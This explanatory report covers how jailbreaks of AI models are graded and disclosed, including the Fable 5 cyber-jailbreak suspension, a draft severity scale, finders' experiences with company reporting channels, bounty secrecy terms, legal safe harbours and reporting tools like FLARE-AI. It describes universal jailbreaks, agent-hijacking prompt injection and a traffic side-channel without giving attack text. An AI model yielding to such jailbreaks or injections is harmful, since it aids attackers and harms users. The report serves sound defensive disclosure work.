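Amazon's investment in Anthropic makes it less likely that Amazon wanted to damage the company, but is irrelevant to whether the researchers judged the danger correctly. Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison quotes. But Anthropic chose her, and a reviewer chosen jointly with the government would have been more persuasive to officials who already distrusted Anthropic.

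The closest thing to an independent check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is notable because the same department had imposed the controls. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and the opinion concerns the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show what Amazon's technique could have unlocked.

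### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company does not say how many attempts it tested, and the figure covers only this technique. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Fable 5 sends a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which, by Anthropic's own account, could identify the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report. An attacker looking for those flaws would therefore lose very little from the block. The classifier reduces risk only if the technique could also have uncovered harder flaws that Opus 4.8 misses, and the published tests don't show whether it could.

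Moussouris had warned in June that no one could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that this happened, because routine coding and debugging make up much of defensive work. Organisations that will never qualify for Mythos 5 are affected most. Her objection is strong, but its importance depends on how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, and Anthropic gives no figure.

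The suspension also led Anthropic to promise that it would notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It will also give government testers more early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Someone who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic can therefore expect the government to learn of it. This is an improvement on June, when officials heard about the problem from an investor and Anthropic had to guess which report they meant.

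### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and has five levels:

- **CJS-0:** none, or informational
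- **CJS-1:** low
- **CJS-2:** medium
- **CJS-3:** high
- **CJS-4:** critical

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A grader chooses a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

**Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, requires output that is expert-level or significantly speeds up experts' work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score falls if only some of the answers are correct and an expert has to pick them out.

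**Breadth** is the number of distinct attack tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.

**Ease of weaponization** depends on how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. A technique that works on the first attempt scores higher than one that needs many skilled attempts.

**Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Scores range from 0, for a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, to the highest score for one that is already public.

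The grader adds the scores:

provisional score = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability

If capability gain is 0, grading stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Otherwise the total determines the provisional level, which graders may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, because the developer has no quick remedy or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another open finding.

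### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool is assumed to have been able to, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a large capability gain and received a serious rating. The same output today rates CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0.

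In the 2021 case, a technique that found Log4Shell and nothing else would score 0 on the breadth axis, which would hold down its total even though the vulnerability endangered systems worldwide. Graders can correct for this by raising the level. Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to do so, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

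Rating a jailbreak against current tools makes sense, because information that everyone already has is no longer dangerous to reveal. But the rating then needs a date, since a jailbreak that deserves an urgent response this month may deserve none next year if free models can do the same thing by then, even if nobody has fixed the flaw.

### Who sets the baseline and who grades

Anthropic's evidence would put Amazon's finding at CJS-0, because weaker models found the same flaws. That rating depends entirely on the first axis. The technique might score high on the other axes, because it is now public and, apart from the manual steps, fairly simple.

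A small disagreement about capability gain can therefore make a large difference. Suppose a jailbreak's scores for breadth, ease and discoverability add up to 6. If one grader thinks it gives an attacker nothing new, the finding is CJS-0. If another thinks it saves an expert a little time and scores the gain at 1, the total becomes 7. A one-point difference on any other axis would change the total by only one.

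The choice of baseline caused much of the June dispute. Anthropic compared Fable 5's answers with what other public models could already do. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models a threat, because they had not passed the level Mythos had set. The official was judging the model by its most dangerous abilities, while Anthropic was judging the answers the jailbreak had produced. A shared scale would help only if both sides agreed on which of these to grade.

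The phrase "widely available" also needs a stricter definition. On 12 June, Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass, which is the right comparison. If graders could also count what jailbroken rivals produce, each company could excuse a weakness by pointing to the same weakness elsewhere. Even with a stricter definition, ratings will fall as companies release stronger models, even if the total danger to the public is growing.

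0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. Anthropic's CJS scale does nearly the opposite, lowering the capability gain when other public models produce similar results. 0DIN's system is better for deciding how many companies to warn, while Anthropic's is better for estimating what an attacker gains from one more vulnerable product.

0DIN's system also scores how much prohibited material a model produces. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes modules for subjects such as illicit drugs and chemical weapons. Each module gives a score from 0 to 100, which feeds into an overall score from 0 to 10. A score for content alone is easier to reproduce because it doesn't depend on what rival tools can do at the time. But it would give a recipe the same score whether it came from a library book or a secret laboratory.

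The CJS draft names no independent grader. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds to a jailbreak, so at first it will grade flaws in its own products. The rule against lowering a total offers limited protection, because Anthropic also chooses the four scores that make up the total. Independent graders would sometimes disagree too, as OSV and INCIBE did when they gave different scores to what appears to be the same flaw in Google's coding agent.

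It would be better if the finder, the developer and a body such as CAISI scored each serious jailbreak separately and published all the results, with the date and the tools they used as a baseline. They could do this without revealing the technique. In June, such a record would have shown whether the government and Anthropic disagreed about what the Amazon researchers had found or about what Fable 5 might do next.

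Anthropic still calls the scale an early draft and is asking for comments. Moussouris's criticism in July concerned the new classifier, but it also points to a gap in the scale. All four axes measure help to attackers, not what defenders lose when a developer blocks the same behaviour. A high rating can justify a quick response, but the developer still needs to estimate separately the harm that the response would do.

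### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

On 24 July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. A working universal jailbreak would be much more dangerous to publish than the screenshots Pliny posted in June.

On the CJS scale, such a jailbreak would score high for breadth, and secrecy could reduce its discoverability score to 0. But the draft allows a 0 for confidentiality only when the reporter is "trusted", and it doesn't specify who decides that. The rating would also have to rise as soon as the text leaked, even though the model had not changed.

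Withholding a jailbreak also prevents the public from checking the claim. The finder can solve this without publishing the text by giving it to the developer and to an outside tester such as UK AISI, which could then announce how often and how widely the jailbreak worked. Users would learn that the product had a serious weakness, and the developer could begin fixing it.

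## What happens to a report: channels, secrecy terms and legal risk

Reporting a flaw privately works only if someone at the company reads the report. When researchers reported flaws to AI companies in 2025 and 2026, some companies fixed the flaw within about two months, while others sent an automated reply or none at all. A researcher may have to sign a permanent secrecy agreement to use the official channel, and may have broken the company's rules just by testing.

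### Three finders and the replies they received

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak. xAI's bug bounty excludes problems with its models' behaviour and directs reports of them to a separate safety address, which Barton-Cooper used. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

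This is the finder's own account, and it doesn't include the model's name or a success rate. xAI may have acted on the email without replying. But without a reply, Barton-Cooper couldn't know whether a fix was coming or how long to wait before warning anyone else.

Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, kept a log of reports to three companies about jailbreaks of their models:

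- **Anthropic:** Rivasseau, who works at McGill University, wrote to the company's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and received no meaningful feedback. Rivasseau then emailed individual Anthropic researchers whose addresses appeared on their papers. One replied, accepted a detailed report and promised to pass it to the right teams.
- **OpenAI:** Rivasseau filed a report through a content-reporting form on 20 May and had useful replies within days. Support staff received a full transcript, thanked Rivasseau and said they had passed the findings on.
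- **Google:** Rivasseau sent two reports with screenshots through the Gemini app's feedback function on 20 May and received no reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave had a similar experience with official channels, and often had to contact people they knew at a company to get a finding noticed, which most outsiders can't do. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, finds that companies dispute how severe a flaw is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

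Rivasseau noticed that by 5 June one of the Gemini models was giving shorter, less detailed harmful answers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a change that Rivasseau had recommended. Rivasseau hoped the report had contributed to Anthropic's decision but didn't claim to know. Without a reply from the company, a finder can't tell a repair from an unrelated update. Rivasseau withheld the code, and the paper appeared in September, more than 90 days after the May reports.

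McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, reported a privacy flaw rather than a jailbreak. They found that someone able to watch a user's encrypted internet traffic, such as an internet provider, could often tell whether a conversation with a chatbot was about a chosen topic. The eavesdropper didn't need to decrypt anything. The two researchers, who work at Microsoft, began notifying providers in June 2025, with help from the company's security response centre. Four companies made repairs that year:

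- **August:** OpenAI and xAI
- **September:** Mistral
- **October:** Microsoft, which rated the flaw as moderate and protected the models it hosts on its Azure cloud service

Other providers declined to fix the flaw, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups. McDonald and Bar Or published in November, five months after the first notices. They say they notified 28 providers, but their results cover 28 models from 11 hosts, so the number of companies notified is uncertain.

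The paper doesn't name the providers that declined or stayed silent, so their customers can't tell that their conversations may still be exposed, even though anyone can download the researchers' code for reproducing the attack. Naming those providers would have given customers a reason to switch services or avoid sensitive subjects.

xAI fixed this flaw within about two months, yet Barton-Cooper's report of a universal jailbreak that autumn drew only an automated reply. The type of flaw may explain the difference, since the privacy flaw endangered xAI's own customers and resembled problems that security teams already handle. But the finders' positions also differed. McDonald and Bar Or had Microsoft's security staff behind them, while Barton-Cooper was writing to a general address. Two cases aren't enough to show which mattered more.

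### What each company accepts

The options for someone who finds a jailbreak depend on the company, the subject of the jailbreak and sometimes the month. The entries for Google, Meta and xAI are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 description.

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection that works at least half the time, and other harmful behaviour by agents; no jailbreaks | Researchers who apply | Launch announcement gives no terms |
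| OpenAI's biology bounties | Universal jailbreaks of a named product, during a set period | Accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and messages |
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Jailbreaks of its safety classifiers | Accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | Anyone, unpaid | No agreement to sign; finder coordinates the date of publication and may tell other affected companies |
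| Google | Security flaws; jailbreaks only through feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | Any user | None described |
| Meta | Security flaws; no jailbreaks | Outside researchers | None described |
| xAI | Security flaws; model problems go to a safety address | Anyone can email | None described |

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for harms that don't count as conventional security flaws. It covers text from a stranger that takes over a user's agent and makes it leak private data or act harmfully, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. That threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing results they can't reproduce, but it also excludes attacks that would be dangerous in practice. An injection that works 30% of the time, sent to ten people, would succeed against at least one of them with a probability of:

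1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The announcement doesn't specify how many attempts a finder must make. In 20 independent attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would reach ten successes about 24% of the time, while one with a 60% rate would fall short about 13% of the time. A finder near the threshold should therefore run many more attempts and report all of them. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

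OpenAI's exclusion covers serious jailbreaks as well as the trivial ones it gives as examples, such as making a model swear or repeat facts that a search engine would find. Serious jailbreaks qualify for payment only during occasional private campaigns. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited specialists to find a single prompt that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first such prompt for GPT-5 and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts. Applications were open for three weeks. Someone who found a similar jailbreak a month later, or one for a different model, could not claim a prize and would have had to report it another way, such as through the form Rivasseau used.

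Anthropic's paid programme is similarly narrow. It covers only jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers that guard Anthropic's models, and Anthropic sets rewards at its own discretion using an internal grading guide. Anthropic opened the separate cyber programme after the government's suspension of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the new terms and ask for an equivalent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks because of outside pressure, not because the risk is greater. The timing fits that explanation, but there is also a safety reason to treat the subjects differently, since a published answer about a biological weapon has much less defensive value than a published software flaw, which defenders can use to protect their systems.

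### How common the exclusions are

The large developers are unusual in addressing the question. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products, chosen from lists kept by the market-research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI flaws.

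Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups: 46 explained how to report AI flaws, 115 had a channel but didn't mention such flaws, and 103 had no channel or refused AI reports outright. Companies that don't mention AI flaws don't always refuse reports of them. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had fixed prompt-injection flaws although its policy didn't mention them.

The companies that did mention AI flaws treated them very differently:

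| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Theft of the model | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Only 11 of the 264 companies mentioned jailbreaks, so the 27% is based on a handful of policies. Even so, the order shows that companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that exposed customers' data or company property, and least willing to accept complaints about what a model says.

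Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to companies in their sample, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably misses security failures that companies fixed quietly. Even so, people who encounter the most publicized harms seldom have a formal way to report them.

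A finder may also have trouble working out which company to report to. Many products run on another firm's model, and users often don't know whose. Piao and colleagues recommend that product makers either forward reports to the model's developer or say whose model they use.

The researchers collected policies only up to August 2025, so they classed OpenAI among companies that excluded AI problems from their bounties and offered a separate, unpaid route. That was no longer fully accurate after March 2026. Google and Meta both excluded jailbreaks, but the researchers placed them in the most supportive subgroup because they published detailed rules for AI reports. A finder should therefore check a company's list of exclusions rather than rely on its reputation for welcoming research.

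### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

According to Piao and colleagues, Google has given two main reasons: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and completely preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. Meta similarly objected that some AI flaws can't be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour aren't separate flaws that it can fix directly.

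The point about the user's own session makes sense for conventional security, because no other customer loses data when someone persuades Gemini to be rude. But it leaves out people who don't use the product, such as those harmed by a weapon that a jailbroken model helped to build.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection probably can't be fully prevented. Google still paid Aonan Guan for a prompt-injection report, and most of the policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it.

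A better argument for Google's position is the likely volume of reports. Anyone can produce a mildly improper answer and claim a reward, and checking thousands of near-duplicates could delay work on serious reports. That would justify a high threshold for payment, such as requiring a universal jailbreak in a dangerous subject, but not the lack of a suitable channel for someone who has already met it.

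Google's thumbs-down button and its form for unlawful content had no place to describe a jailbreak method that worked across many requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the button, which let them label an answer unsafe but gave no acknowledgement or way to follow the report. The form warned that Google might take no action. A finder who used these channels would have to submit dangerous answers one at a time and hope that someone noticed the pattern.

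### The argument over secrecy agreements

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone from sharing specified information. The best reason to use one in a biology bounty is that early publication could give attackers a working jailbreak before the company has blocked it. The model's answers may also be dangerous even after the jailbreak stops working. If participants revealed the test questions, the company could no longer reuse them to compare successive models.

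Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need to protect prompts and harmful answers, but object that the current agreements cover much more and have no end date. Anthropic bars participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers findings and communications as well as prompts and answers. If a participant had broken GPT-5's safeguards in the 2025 bounty, the agreement would have barred them from disclosing even that fact publicly. OpenAI could announce the result, but it would have little commercial reason to.

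When a jailbreak works on several companies' products, a participant who has signed an agreement with one company may not be free to warn the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share such information. This helps only if the first company passes the report on, which the finder cannot check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose exceptions to the agreements for governments and other affected companies, and would let finders publish a general account once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed.

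Joining a bounty is voluntary, but a finder who refuses the terms may have no other reliable channel, and some then publish on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty but thought the NDA was too much to ask. Others complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their submissions. These comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away, but a programme that loses even a few may miss the most serious flaws.

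Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak instead of reporting it. Its own open cyber programme pays nothing, which is a weakness by that reasoning. Under the existing programmes, people who find the most dangerous jailbreaks must choose between being paid but permanently bound to secrecy and being free to speak but having no suitable channel for their report.

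A company can delay publication without requiring outright secrecy. In its general bug bounty for security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. A fixed deadline, such as the 90 days customary for software flaws, would protect users during a repair without letting the company postpone publication indefinitely.

Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from answering. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could help someone sue its developer for negligence. This could explain xAI's silence, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that it does. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and can show when the company received it.

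### When finders notify nobody

Some researchers decide that a report would add nothing. Owiredu-Ashley jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in a small test and notified none of the three companies before publishing. The general approaches were already well known from earlier research, and Owiredu-Ashley had found no new technical flaw. Owiredu-Ashley kept the exact prompts private, but other researchers could request them.

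This is a reasonable argument against an embargo, since delaying a paper can't keep a method secret when anyone can read about it elsewhere. It is a weaker argument against sending a report, because the companies may know about a method without knowing that a particular version of it works on their current model. The private prompts would have let them test that and add the failures to their training material. Sending the prompts in a short email takes the finder little effort and doesn't have to delay publication.

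The case for giving companies advance notice is stronger when a familiar jailbreak produces a much more dangerous result. If an old method starts to elicit useful help with a weapon because the model has improved, the companies should hear about the new capability before the public does.

### The legal position of an uninvited tester

Someone who tests a hosted system without an invitation usually breaks its terms of use. Goldman reports in *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited the research needed to find flaws in their systems. A company can close the tester's account and, in principle, sue for breach of contract.

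Losing an account is the more immediate danger. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI writes that companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws. A ban can cut a study short and prevent the researcher from checking whether a fix works. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that even an implied threat of a ban discourages research. Longpre added in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that people without an elite position may also worry about their chances of a job at the company.

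Computer-misuse law is less clear. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, warned in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Testing whether a chatbot gives biased advice or forbidden instructions may not count as security research, though testing whether a stranger can steal a user's email looks like it does. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so it doesn't prevent a company from suing or protect a tester in another country.

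Copyright law adds another uncertainty. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the government can grant exemptions. Researchers asked for an exemption for testing AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from the ban on bypassing locks. The refusal left testers without an explicit exemption if a company claimed that jailbreaking its chatbot broke copyright law, though it didn't establish that jailbreaking does so.

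### Safe harbours for AI research

Longpre and 22 co-authors examined seven developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI. In 2024 they asked companies to promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could adopt both without waiting for new laws.

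The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher's jailbreak attempts look much like an attacker's. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research, attackers would make the same claim. The company could let researchers register in advance, or restore an account after a review of what the person did with the results. A register held by the company would give it a list of its critics, so an independent body would be better placed to run the registration.

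HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. A company that adopts it promises to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised and take no legal action over it;
- make limited exceptions to terms of use that would prohibit the research;
- support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

HackerOne defines good faith partly by how testers use their results, which should mainly help keep the system or its users safe. Testers may lose protection if they demand payment before revealing a flaw, cause unnecessary damage or copy the system to build a competitor.

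The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If an airline adopts the safe harbour for a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model, the airline can authorise tests of its own service but not of the model underneath. OpenAI could still close the researcher's account or object to the test. The airline would have promised to support the researcher against a legal claim, but it couldn't make OpenAI withdraw one. HackerOne didn't say in its announcement which companies had adopted the safe harbour.

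Older safe harbours may not cover jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't. But these clauses usually protect only research within the policy's scope, and most policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. A finder could therefore follow a company's published disclosure policy and still have no clear protection.

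Rules written for ordinary software can also conflict with good measurement. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic, in its responsible disclosure policy, asks testers to do only the minimum needed to show that a flaw exists. One successful attempt may be enough for a leaked password, but if a jailbreak works 1% of the time, the tester may need hundreds of attempts to measure the rate and hundreds more to check a repair. A useful safe harbour would allow that many attempts and include rules for storing any dangerous answers.

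Until a company publishes such terms, a tester's best protection is written permission that names the system, the subjects and the number of attempts. Asking may delay the work, and the company may refuse. Someone who already has a dangerous jailbreak shouldn't keep testing it merely to strengthen the report, because the developer can run the remaining tests without putting the finder's account at risk.

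## Proposals for a shared system of flaw reports

To report a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, someone has to find each company's reporting channel and fill in a different form for each. Longpre says in a talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, that people usually tell nobody, email one company, or post the flaw on social media before anyone else can claim it. Several groups have proposed a single report that would reach everyone affected. Parts of such a system now exist, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

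### One report for every company

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI needs its own version of coordinated disclosure, one that extends beyond security. In *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a group of 34 researchers, lawyers and security specialists (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asked people who find flaws to use a standard report and follow agreed rules for testing. They asked developers to accept reports of many kinds of flaw and to promise testers a safe harbour. They also called for better infrastructure to distribute each report to everyone it concerns.

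In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise what the standard report contains. The finder identifies the system, records when the flaw appeared, describes it, explains how to reproduce it and names the policy it violates. Tags help the recipient decide what to handle first. If the flaw lies in a model's answers, the finder should also state how often the bad answers appear.

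Longpre and Appel want developers to replace the usual company email address with a reporting system. Someone who finds a flaw could then stay anonymous and still answer questions while the company reproduces the flaw and works to fix it.

Their proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would send reports to model developers, hosting services, makers of apps built on the model, suppliers of training data and government agencies. Someone who finds a flaw would therefore no longer need to know which products run on which model. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it.

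### A completed report

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak on an open-weight model, Model A, and suspects that it also works on two hosted products, B and C. The researcher's report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model A, version 2, run on the finder's own computer with default settings |
| Time of tests | 14 September 2026, 09:00 to 17:00 UTC |
| Description | One way of framing requests makes the model help with cyberattacks it normally refuses to discuss |
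| How to reproduce it | Exact text and transcripts in a separate file, for developers only |
| How often it works | 62 of 200 new requests with the jailbreak, 4 of the same 200 without it; one try each, all answers checked by a person |
| Policy violated | The developer's ban on help with cyberattacks |
| Harm | None known; malicious use is possible |
| Product B | Suspected, not tested: its maker advertises it as a fine-tuned version of Model A |
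| Product C | Suspected, not tested: the jailbreak also worked on an unrelated open model, for 18 of 200 requests (3 without it) |
| Disclosure | Nothing published yet; sent to developers on 16 September, public summary planned for 15 November |

The success rate on Model A is 31%, with a plausible range of about 25% to 38%, so the developer knows that one or two failed attempts would not disprove the report.

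The entries for B and C give reasons to suspect that the products are affected, rather than listing them as affected. B is more urgent because fine-tuned models often share the original's weaknesses. The finder did not run the attack text against either complete system because the products' terms forbid it, but the makers of both products can.

The final entry covers whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. Companies and coordinators told the developers of FLARE-AI, a new reporting tool, that they urgently need to know this. Of the existing forms the developers examined, only CERT/CC's and Google's included the question.

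### FLARE-AI

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems before building their own. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one OpenAI form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Only three systems let finders stay anonymous. Most systems asked for a model's name but not for details such as its version or whether the finder used a website, an API or another company's product. Developers said they need those details to find the fault.

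The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one. FLARE-AI therefore has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows only those relevant to the case. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone use it maliciously?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, FLARE-AI directs the finder to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, it produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients based on the answers. The finder can send the file to any of them or just download it.

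Success rate is an optional field in FLARE-AI. That makes sense when a member of the public reports a single alarming answer, but a jailbreak report without a success rate is hard to check. FLARE-AI could require the numbers of attempts and successes whenever someone reports a repeatable attack.

One possible recipient is VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists will review each report from FLARE-AI and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notices. Someone who finds a jailbreak would then have an intermediary with decades of experience, though CERT/CC can decline cases.

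FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened to the public on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, wrote that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. They did not say how many reports it had handled or how many flaws had been fixed. For the research paper, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues had security researchers use early versions to report flaws they had already found. The team corrected the confusing terms and missing options that these sessions revealed. The sessions could not show whether companies repair flaws faster with FLARE-AI, and the paper leaves that question to future research.

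A federal project that began at about the same time has a similar purpose but covers different flaws. An executive order of 2 June 2026, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle. The announcement covers flaws in software and networks, including those that AI helps to find, but does not mention jailbreaks. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, Gold Eagle takes outside reports through a platform with the same full name as VINCE. If it is the same platform, jailbreak reports from FLARE-AI may have to compete for attention with a growing number of ordinary software flaws.

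### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in August 2026 would specialise in flaws in AI models. It would have four functions:

- accept reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are;
- grade each report by a standard that all the leading developers help to write, with outside specialists checking the dangerous answers;
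- notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo, and help the companies share remedies;
- pay finders with money from the companies, help them publish under their own names after the embargo, and release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

Unlike FLARE-AI, the clearinghouse would judge reports as well as deliver them. At present, developers mostly grade jailbreaks of their own products. Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its grading rules in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. Ideally, finders could appeal to an independent expert. A company that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to include the case in its published statistics.

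The identity checks conflict with Longpre and Appel's call for anonymous reporting. A clearinghouse needs to know whom it is paying and should not share dangerous material with strangers. But a finder who has broken a company's terms of use may stay silent rather than give their name. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and check identities only when someone wants payment or access to other people's findings.

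Notifying governments and companies at the same time would avoid some of the confusion of June 2026, when Anthropic had to guess which report had led to the order against Fable 5. But it would also let officials act before the company had tested the claim. The clearinghouse could reduce that danger by including in the notice its own provisional grade and a list of what it had not yet checked.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can already warn one another about jailbreaks and share remedies under its information-sharing agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, although private sharing would be hard for outsiders to see.

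### Transluce's disclosure policy

Finders can adopt clear rules without waiting for a clearinghouse. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, sets out what the non-profit research group will do with flaws it discovers while testing AI systems. Under the policy, Transluce treats security vulnerabilities differently from what it calls behavioral flaws.

To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

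1. People widely agree that it is undesirable.
2. Malicious actors could use it to cause concrete harm soon, and would gain meaningful help from it.
3. A specific and feasible technical fix exists.

Transluce's disclosure policy covers ordinary security flaws and a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as jailbreaks that are universal or that unlock help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, it will generally publish the flaw within 60 days of telling the developer, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

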